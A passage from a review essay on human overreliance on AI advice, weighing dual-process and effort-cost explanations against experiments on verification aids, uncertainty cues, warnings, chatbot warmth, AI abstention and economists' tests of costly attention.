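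These findings fit the effort-cost account well. People read far more of the evidence when it was one click away, and less when an explanation had already picked out the relevant parts. The explanations don't seem to have misled them, perhaps because people could easily compare an explanation with the documents it described.

Other features of the experiment also encouraged checking. Participants had to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use, so checking was the whole task. In an early version they had to judge the claims themselves, and some read the documents so closely that they paid little attention to the AI. In the experiment itself, participants could choose "more research" without doing any, so expressing doubt took no effort, whereas Kim's participants had to commit to one of two answers. And since every group had the documents, we can't tell from the experiment how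 much overreliance they prevented.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for food scientists that combines easy checking with a forcing step. It shows the evidence behind a chatbot's answer before it reveals the answer. Six people with food-science experience used it, and some traced errors to the evidence or to the way the system had looked it up. But they had no way to spot a missing fact that the system hadn't retrieved and they didn't already know. In the checking rule, *q* is then zero, and neither a shorter check nor a more alert user can help.

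### Marks of uncertainty

A chatbot can express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". All the percentages it lists are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

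Both accounts can explain this response, because an expression of doubt lowers the user's estimate of *p* and also interrupts the smooth reading that makes an answer feel right. Whether it improves decisions depends on whether the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Warren's experiment balanced the claims so that the AI's certainty was unrelated to whether it was correct. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, despite having the evidence in front of them.

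Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared several designs on 400 people, who answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One design highlighted in red or pink the words that the model had been least sure of when it generated them. Another argued for an answer without stating it, so that readers had to work out which option it supported. A third added a sentence reminding people to verify the information. The percentages below cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's:

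| Advice on the logic questions | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% | 10 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% | 14 points |
| With the answer implied | 37% | 58% | 21 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% | 27 points |

Highlighting significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice also fell, by 14 points, though that drop could be due to chance. People who saw highlights rated the AI's advice as less accurate and less helpful, so the highlights may have lowered their opinion of all the advice without showing them which parts to check. A model's uncertainty about a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because it can be high when the model is choosing between two synonyms in a true claim and low when the model writes a false number.

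Participants also estimated how many beans a jar held. When the AI's answer was only implied, they had to do the last step of its calculation themselves, and they were less willing to use good advice. Only 67% moved their estimate towards the AI's figure when doing so would have helped, compared with 91% of people who saw the figure. Bo and colleagues think people weighed the effort of working out the advice against its benefit and decided it wasn't worth it. The implied answer made advice harder to use but no easier to check, and people used less of both the good and the bad advice.

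### General and specific warnings

The one-sentence reminder to verify has the largest difference in the table. On the effort-cost account it should do almost nothing, since it doesn't shorten the check or identify which answers to doubt. The evidence for it is fragile. Bo and colleagues ran twelve tests of whether a design improved the ratio of useful to harmful reliance, and only one, a test of the reminder, passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.04). Neither the fall in wrong advice accepted nor the rise in right advice accepted was clearly significant alone, and the reminder didn't improve the ratio on the bean jars.

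Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the designs they cover. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, measures such as disclaimers made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

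More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people caught more errors, in three kinds of task, after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. The checking rule shows why such a description should help. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time overall, but only half the time on dates, which make up a quarter of its answers, and 90% of the time on everything else. If 50 cents is at stake on each answer and checking fixes nine errors in ten, a person who knows only the overall figure will never open a source that takes 40 seconds to check. A person who knows about the dates should spend up to 67 seconds checking each date and up to 13 seconds on any other answer. She will open the source for every date and catch more than half of all the errors.

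A specific warning could also work by making a date look suspicious before the user accepts it, as the dual-process account would suggest. Nobody seems to have tested whether people are naturally more careful with subjects where AI often makes mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found no experiment that varied only the subject of the answer.

Warnings are also harder to make effective when an organisation runs the chatbot. Customers reasonably treat an airline's chatbot as a source of the airline's own policy, so they have little reason to compare its answer with the airline's website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though correct information was available elsewhere on the site. Checking may have been quick, but it would have seemed pointless to a customer who believed the answer. A ruling like this gives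 the organisation a reason to keep customers from being misled. It could show the policy text beside the chatbot's answer, which would help under either explanation.

### A warm tone

A friendly manner doesn't make an answer easier to check or more likely to be right. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested its effect on 199 people, who each answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot, warm for some participants and neutral for the others, suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on three. Everyone could look things up online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

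People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Yazan and colleagues report this effect only for wrong answers, whereas agreement with right answers should also have risen if warmth worked by making the chatbot seem more accurate. They suggest that the effect appears when people are uncertain. Under the dual-process account, friendliness could be another surface sign that makes an answer feel right. The effort-cost account would need to add a term to its formula, such as the discomfort of contradicting someone pleasant. The experiment did not test either idea.

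Whether people checked at all depended mostly on their existing opinion of chatbots and little on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others never did. Under the dual-process account, this would reflect a general impression of chatbots, but the checking rule also predicts it, because a person whose beliefs about accuracy and effort stay the same should make the same decision each time. Yazan and colleagues describe the constant checkers as underreliant because these participants assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. But the chatbot was wrong half the time, so checking every answer was a good policy here.

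People who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. A second chatbot gives a direct answer to compare, whereas a search still leaves the user to find the relevant passage. This check is quick, but the experiment probably overstated its benefit. The researchers had chosen the first chatbot's wrong answers, so a second system was not especially likely to repeat them. Two real chatbots trained on similar text might make the same mistakes.

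### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

When an AI declines to answer the questions it would probably get wrong, users see fewer wrong answers. The checking rule implies that they should also check the remaining answers less. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions for Rosa and gets 20 wrong, each question is worth 50 cents, and a 20-second check repairs 90% of errors. Each check costs 6.7 cents and gains 9 cents on average, so Rosa checks every answer and accepts only two wrong ones. A new version declines 25 of the questions, including 15 it would have got wrong. Only five of its 75 answers are wrong, so a check gains just 3 cents on average. Rosa stops checking because each check would cost more than it gains, and she accepts all five wrong answers, three more than before.

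Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an AI's refusals to advise. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions and never learned whether they had decided correctly. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and it declined to advise on some decisions, which the researchers had picked at random. All the advice given was sound, so the experiment measured how readily people accept good advice and can't show whether abstention makes them accept more bad advice.

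When the AI sometimes declined to give advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, while people with little confidence in their knowledge tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental burden of repeatedly comparing the AI's recommendations with one's own opinion. In their account, refusals gave confident participants a break from this burden but gave the others no relief, because they were left with a decision they found hard.

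The confident participants who received advice every time accepted less of it as the session went on, which neither account of overreliance predicts. Both treat accepting advice as less tiring than examining it, so people should accept more as they grow weary. These participants seem to have found it easier to reject the advice and keep the opinion they already had. Either account could accommodate the result by allowing that taking the AI's answer is easier for people with no view on a question, while ignoring it is easier for people who already feel sure.

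## Can any evidence tell the two explanations apart?

Neither account predicted how the confident participants in the finance experiment behaved, but each could explain it with a small extra assumption. If an extra assumption can always explain an unexpected result, the accounts may be two descriptions of the same process, or too flexible for evidence to contradict.

### One process or two?

One reason to merge the two explanations is that their founding papers overlap. Buçinca and colleagues accept that the effort of analysis puts people off, and Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that people weigh that effort subconsciously.

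The two explanations can be combined. When Rosa sees a suggestion, she makes a fast, automatic judgement about whether checking it is worth the effort. Usually it isn't, so she accepts the suggestion. When it is, she starts to think analytically. Dual-process theory describes the two kinds of thinking, and the effort-cost account explains when she switches from one to the other. In the card-drawing experiment of Kool and colleagues, people avoided the more demanding deck even when they said they hadn't noticed a difference, which shows that such a judgement is possible.

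The two explanations can be merged only if the quick judgement responds to the factors in the checking rule, which are the AI's accuracy, the chance that a check will succeed, the stakes and the effort. If it does, Rosa is weighing those factors, whether or not she knows it. If it responds instead to fluent wording or a link under the answer, she has a habit that saves effort, and the checking rule will predict her behaviour poorly whenever a fluent answer is likely to be wrong. So whether the explanations are compatible depends partly on how people behave.

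Vasconcelos and colleagues present their account as a rival to earlier theories, which overstates the difference. They argue that overreliance is a strategic choice and that earlier theories treated it as an inevitable feature of human thinking. But Buçinca and colleagues had already built three interfaces that reduced it.

The two accounts differ over whether the person registers that the AI's answer might be wrong. On both, she doesn't notice the error itself, because she hasn't checked. On the effort-cost account, Rosa has some estimate of the risk, such as one error in five, and accepts it to avoid the effort of checking. She would gladly take a check that required no effort. On the dual-process account, she doesn't consider whether the suggestion is right, so she might pass over even an effortless check.

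### Where the predictions differ

The response to pay in the maze experiments counts against only the strictest dual-process account. A sharper test would vary both the reward and whether people are forced to pause before accepting the AI's advice. Once the reward is large, forcing people to pause should add little if they skip checks because the reward is too small, but it should still help if they skip them because it doesn't occur to them to check. Neither founding experiment could test this, because Buçinca and colleagues paid every participant on the same terms and Vasconcelos and colleagues forced no one to pause.

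**Case-by-case or blanket acceptance.** People who go by a general impression of the AI should accept its advice at much the same rate everywhere, while people who weigh each case should check where checking is easy or errors are likely. Blanket acceptance doesn't refute the effort-cost account, since someone weighing each case would treat cases that look alike the same way. Selective acceptance is stronger evidence. In the first maze experiment, people without highlighted routes accepted far more wrong exits in medium mazes than in small ones. The same people did both sizes with the same AI, so their general impression of it can't explain the gap. A defender of the dual-process account could answer that the right exit is nearly visible in a small, ten-by-ten maze, so people easily notice when the AI's advice conflicts with it.

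The maze experiments also had little chance of detecting the effect of people's general impression of the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed everything they knew to affect trust. They always called the system "the AI", described its answers as suggestions, withheld its accuracy and gave no feedback after practice. That was a sensible way to isolate effort, but it means the experiments can't show how much trust contributes elsewhere.

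The effort-cost account is weakest at explaining why people accept errors that take no effort to catch. In the experiments, some people accepted a maze route that stopped short of the exit, a profession that hardly anyone chose unaided for a biography, or a factual answer whose explanation contradicted itself. But each result could be explained another way, such as by a tiny sample, a one-penny reward or people not having read the explanation.

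**Confidence.** In Shaw and Nave's third study, people were no less sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong, which suggests that few of them had doubts and ignored them. But this doesn't tell the two explanations apart, because someone who decides not to check has no more reason to be less sure when the advice is wrong than someone who never thinks of checking.

The level of people's confidence is more informative than its flatness. They averaged 82% confidence on questions where they could consult the chatbot and 77.5% on the one where they couldn't. With the chatbot available, their accuracy was 50% without rewards and feedback and 63% with them. People knowingly taking a risk should be about as confident as they think the AI is accurate, so 82% looks like they were unaware of the risk. But nobody had told them that the chatbot would be wrong half the time, so 82% would also be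 reasonable for someone who knowingly took the risk but believed the chatbot was good.

Confidence did predict accuracy somewhat. Each extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a right answer, so a person who was right half the time when 60% sure would be right about 64% of the time when 90% sure.

A cleaner experiment would tell people that the AI is right 80% of the time and ask how sure they are of each answer. Their confidence in the answers they accept without checking should cluster around 80% if they are taking a calculated risk, and well above 80% if those answers simply feel right.

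### Watching people decide

Blanchard and colleagues classify both the maze experiments and Bo and colleagues' LSAT experiment as measuring only reliance. People's final answers show what advice they accepted, but whether they checked it has to be inferred.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) uses action logs to show how people answered questions about videos. In 41.9% of the cases where an AI assistant was available, they asked it without watching the segment that held the answer. In 25.5%, they watched the segment and didn't ask. The gap was wider for long videos, which take more time to watch, as the effort-cost account predicts.

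The logs also show how often people asked the assistant and then checked the video. With a helpful assistant, they did this in 7.9% of cases for short videos and 9.9% for long ones. With a deceptive assistant, the figures were 15.7% and 13.8%. Deceptive answers therefore raised checking by 7.8 points for short videos and 3.9 points for long ones. The increase suggests that some people sensed a problem, and the larger increase for short videos suggests that whether they pursued it depended on how long checking would take. Most people still didn't check, and the logs can't show whether they had doubts.

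Response times alone are weak evidence, because a person who accepts advice quickly may have decided earlier to trust the AI. If people took longer to accept wrong advice than right advice, that would be a sign of doubt, but equal times could mean either that they didn't check the advice or that they checked it and noticed nothing wrong.

Eye movements could show whether a participant followed a highlighted route as far as the wall it crossed. A participant who never looked at the wall skipped the check, while one who looked at the crossing and still accepted the route failed at some later step. *In the user's eyes we find trust* (2023) uses gaze to predict trust in an AI, but trust is a poor substitute for evidence of checking, since a trusting person may still check and a distrustful one may be too tired to. The maze, meal and reasoning-puzzle experiments did not record gaze.

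Researchers could adapt the two-stage experiments that De Neys draws on. Participants would accept or reject a suggestion within a few seconds, rate their confidence, and then decide again with no time limit. If they were less confident when they hurriedly accepted wrong advice than when they hurriedly accepted correct advice, that would mean people sense errors before they analyse them.

Shaw and Nave's time-pressure study is the closest evidence, though it compared different people rather than the same people's first and second answers. People with unlimited time weren't noticeably less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers.

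Another approach is to fit models to many decisions and infer a strategy that would produce them. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that models which predict the choices people make with AI assistance often reveal little about the thinking behind those choices. It proposes an interpretable framework for how different forms of assistance alter decisions, and reports that the framework predicts accurately even from limited data.

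*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a person will leave the next task to an AI or do it herself, with and without a cue about the AI's reliability. For each past task, the model receives one of three codes: the person left it to the AI, did it herself and agreed with the AI's result, or did it herself and disagreed. The codes record agreement only for tasks the person did herself because that is mainly how people learn about an AI. Such a model can predict reliance well without showing which explanation is right, since a history of agreement would produce both a good general impression of the AI and a high estimate of its accuracy.

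### People who enjoy thinking

If overreliance comes from a reluctance to think, people who score high on Need for Cognition should be less prone to it. Three of the studies measured this trait, and their results are mixed.

Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score. The percentages below cover the choice of which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

| | High scorers, advice at once | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, advice at once | Low scorers, forcing |
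|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the AI's mistake | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |

The paper concludes that forcing helped high scorers more. Their overreliance fell by a statistically significant 20 points, while low scorers' fell by 13 points, which was not significant. But significance in only one group doesn't establish a difference between the groups, and the seven-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, calculated from the published standard errors. The evidence for unequal benefit is a little better on the full decision, including the replacement, where high scorers went from 2% to 11% correct and low scorers from 3% to 6%.

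In the first row, where the advice was shown at once, people who enjoy thinking copied the AI's mistakes more often than those who enjoy it less (77% of the time compared with 50%), which neither explanation predicts. The averages imply that high scorers also removed the right ingredient more often when the AI was right (roughly 85% compared with 57%), so they followed the advice more in general. Low scorers weren't resisting bad advice, since they found the right ingredient no more often and made more than twice as many mistakes of their own. Perhaps some of them were choosing carelessly, without reading the AI's suggestion.

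Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered a prediction that in large mazes, highlighted routes would matter less to people who enjoy thinking, because those people would check either way. They didn't find this. The estimated interaction was 0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49, which includes sizeable effects in either direction. They suggest that large mazes are so laborious that even keen thinkers skip the check. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, highlights did help less as enjoyment of thinking rose, as predicted. Because this explanation and the supporting result both came after the main test failed, they deserve less weight than a successful prediction would.

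Shaw and Nave's results differ between the decision to consult the chatbot and the decision to follow it. In their first study, people who scored higher on enjoyment of thinking consulted the chatbot less (odds ratio 0.65, where below 1 means less often) and were more accurate when it was wrong. Among people who consulted it, scores didn't reliably predict who followed it (0.74, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.51). The second study also found no clear effect on following. Across all three studies combined, a higher score did predict less surrender compared with successful correction (0.46, from 0.33 to 0.64). That figure lies inside the first study's interval, so the results don't conflict. The combined comparison counts only corrections that reached the right answer, so it may reflect that people who enjoy thinking are better at these puzzles.

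This evidence does little to separate the two accounts. Dual-process theorists take Need for Cognition to measure how readily someone engages in analytical thinking, while effort-cost theorists take it to measure how little that thinking bothers them. Both accounts can explain why keen thinkers gain more from forcing, either because they make use of the pause or because they find the extra thought less burdensome. Both could also have explained the opposite result, on the grounds that keen thinkers were already checking.

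The trait would be more informative on errors that take no effort to catch, such as a mismatch between two numbers on the screen. If effort holds people back, these errors should be equally easy for everyone to catch and scores shouldn't matter. If people instead differ in how readily they start analysing at all, high scorers should still catch more of these errors.

### Can a cost be invented to fit any behaviour?

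The effort-cost account explains awkward results in opposite ways. Highlights didn't help in medium mazes because the mazes were too easy, and keen thinkers didn't stand out in large mazes because those were too hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues also set aside trust and intrinsic rewards, either of which could be added to the account as another cost or benefit. A critic can fairly ask what behaviour would contradict it.

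The account's defenders can reply that it still predicts which way a change in effort or reward should move people. A stronger reply is that economists have worked out which patterns of choice no cost of attention, however strange, could produce.

Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published the test in 2015. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) explains it with data from an experiment by Dean and Nathaniel Neligh. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to their chance of winning a cash prize. They were right 67% of the time when the reward was 5 points and 71% of the time when it was 40.

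The expected winnings across the two stakes are

5 × 0.67 + 40 × 0.71 = 31.75.

Now suppose that people had paid the high-stakes amount of attention when 5 points were at stake and the low-stakes amount when 40 were:

5 × 0.71 + 40 × 0.67 = 30.35.

Swapping the two amounts of attention leaves their total cost unchanged, whatever that cost is. So if the swap had raised the winnings, no cost of attention could explain why people divided it as they did. Here the swap lowers the winnings, so the data pass the test. With more than two stakes, the test covers every way of rotating the amounts of attention among them. Caplin and colleagues call this condition No Improving Attention Cycles.

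A companion condition, No Improving Action Switches, covers how people use the information they have. It requires that they could not do better by replacing every choice of one kind with another. Rosa fails it because three of the five suggestions she rejected were right, so she would have scored one more point by accepting all five. Effort can't explain this, since accepting is no harder than rejecting. Five choices are too few to prove much, but the same pattern over thousands would mean that she underrates the AI or misreads the signs of error.

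Caplin and colleagues also test a rival idea, that people have a fixed capacity for attention and use all of it whatever the reward. If so, participants would have been as accurate for 5 points as for 40, and would have won 5 × 0.71 = 3.55 points on average at the lower stake. They won about 3.35, so they could have been more accurate but made the extra effort only when the reward was larger. In several earlier experiments, people's results also contradicted the fixed-capacity idea when they counted balls or judged which colour or shape was most common. When judging angles, they were about as accurate at every reward. Perhaps they could not have judged the angles any better by looking harder, or the rewards were too small to make further effort worthwhile.

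Applied to AI advice, the test could reverse the meaning of a familiar result. Suppose an AI gives 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and that anyone who rejects a wrong one finds the right answer:

| Pay for a right answer | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Overreliance | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 84 |
| 50 cents | 66 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 35% | 79 |

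Overreliance falls sharply when the pay rises from 1 to 50 cents per question, but accuracy also falls, from 84% to 79%. If people swapped the attention they gave the two kinds of question, their expected winnings from one of each would rise from 40.3 cents (0.84 × 1 + 0.79 × 50) to 42.8 cents (0.79 × 1 + 0.84 × 50). The swap would take the same total effort, so no cost of effort can explain these choices. The higher pay has made people warier of all advice without making them better judges of it. This case can't be distinguished from real checking in a study that reports only how often people accept wrong suggestions.

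No one appears to have run these tests on people's choices with AI advice. Chen and colleagues use the same theory of costly attention to prove how advice could affect a rational person's decisions. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) uses the theory to model how much effort users should put into telling an AI what they want before relying on its recommendations. Caplin and colleagues mention applying the tests to a machine-learning system that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, but those choices were made by the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment on pay is suited to the tests because it varied the reward and included both right and wrong suggestions. Its 114 participants should have made a few hundred decisions about wrong suggestions at each pay rate.

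Passing these tests would not settle which explanation is right. They check whether people act as if they weigh effort against reward, so someone with an unconscious habit of responding to stakes would pass. So would someone who never weighs anything and is equally accurate at every stake, since swapping equal amounts of attention between stakes changes nothing. The tests also assume that people know how often the AI is right, so a careful person who is wrong about that could fail.

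### Wrong beliefs and failed checks

Even someone who perfectly weighs the effort of checking can rely too much on an AI if they overestimate its accuracy or can't judge its answer, as with the ambiguous biographies.

The decomposition by Guo and colleagues helps to separate these causes. It compares a person's score with two benchmarks. The first is the score of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. The second is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does but chooses the right occasions. The reliance loss is the gap between the two benchmarks, and the discrimination loss is the gap between the second benchmark and the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the same quantity, which puts them on a common scale.

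Suppose three people each disagree with an AI on 100 questions. The AI is right on 70 and the person is right on the other 30. On 60 of the questions the AI's evidence looks sound, and the AI is right on 57 of them. On the other 40 its evidence looks thin, and the AI is right on 13. The best policy is for people to follow the AI on the 60 and keep their own answers on the 40, which gives 57 + 27 = 84 right answers.

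| What the person does | Overreliance | Right answers | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 70 | 70 | 14 | 0 |
| Accepts all the sound answers and half of the thin ones | 55% | 77 | 77 | 7 | 0 |
| Accepts 60 answers at random | 60% | 54 | 84 | 0 | 30 |

The second and third people overrely on the AI by nearly the same amount. The second can see which evidence is thin but gives the AI too much credit, so telling her its track record on thin evidence should help. The third follows the AI exactly as often as she should, but she can't tell, or hasn't checked, which answers to follow. Neither her track record with the AI nor a warning to trust it less will help her.

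The decomposition doesn't isolate the two accounts. A person who accepts everything has the same reliance loss whether she never thought of checking, believes the AI is nearly perfect, or has concluded that checking isn't worth her time. Guo and colleagues' benchmarks also ignore effort, so a sensible decision to skip a check still shows up as a loss. Telling the causes apart requires changing one thing at a time:

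| Cause of the accepted error | What should reduce it | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| The possibility of error never came to mind | A pause, or an error that catches the eye | A faster check that people must choose to open |
| Checking wasn't worth the effort | A faster check, or higher stakes | A reminder that the AI can make mistakes |
| The person overrates the AI | Its track record, or feedback on each answer | A pause without new information |
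| The person can't tell right from wrong | Training, or evidence that settles the question | Higher stakes |

Existing results offer some evidence for the last two causes. In Shaw and Nave's third study, feedback may have corrected people's beliefs about the chatbot. In their first study, people who scored higher on the short reasoning test were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers (odds ratio 0.23, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.44), whereas Need for Cognition did not predict whether people followed them. That suggests ability matters more than willingness, although the reasoning score did not predict whether people followed the chatbot's advice in the second study.
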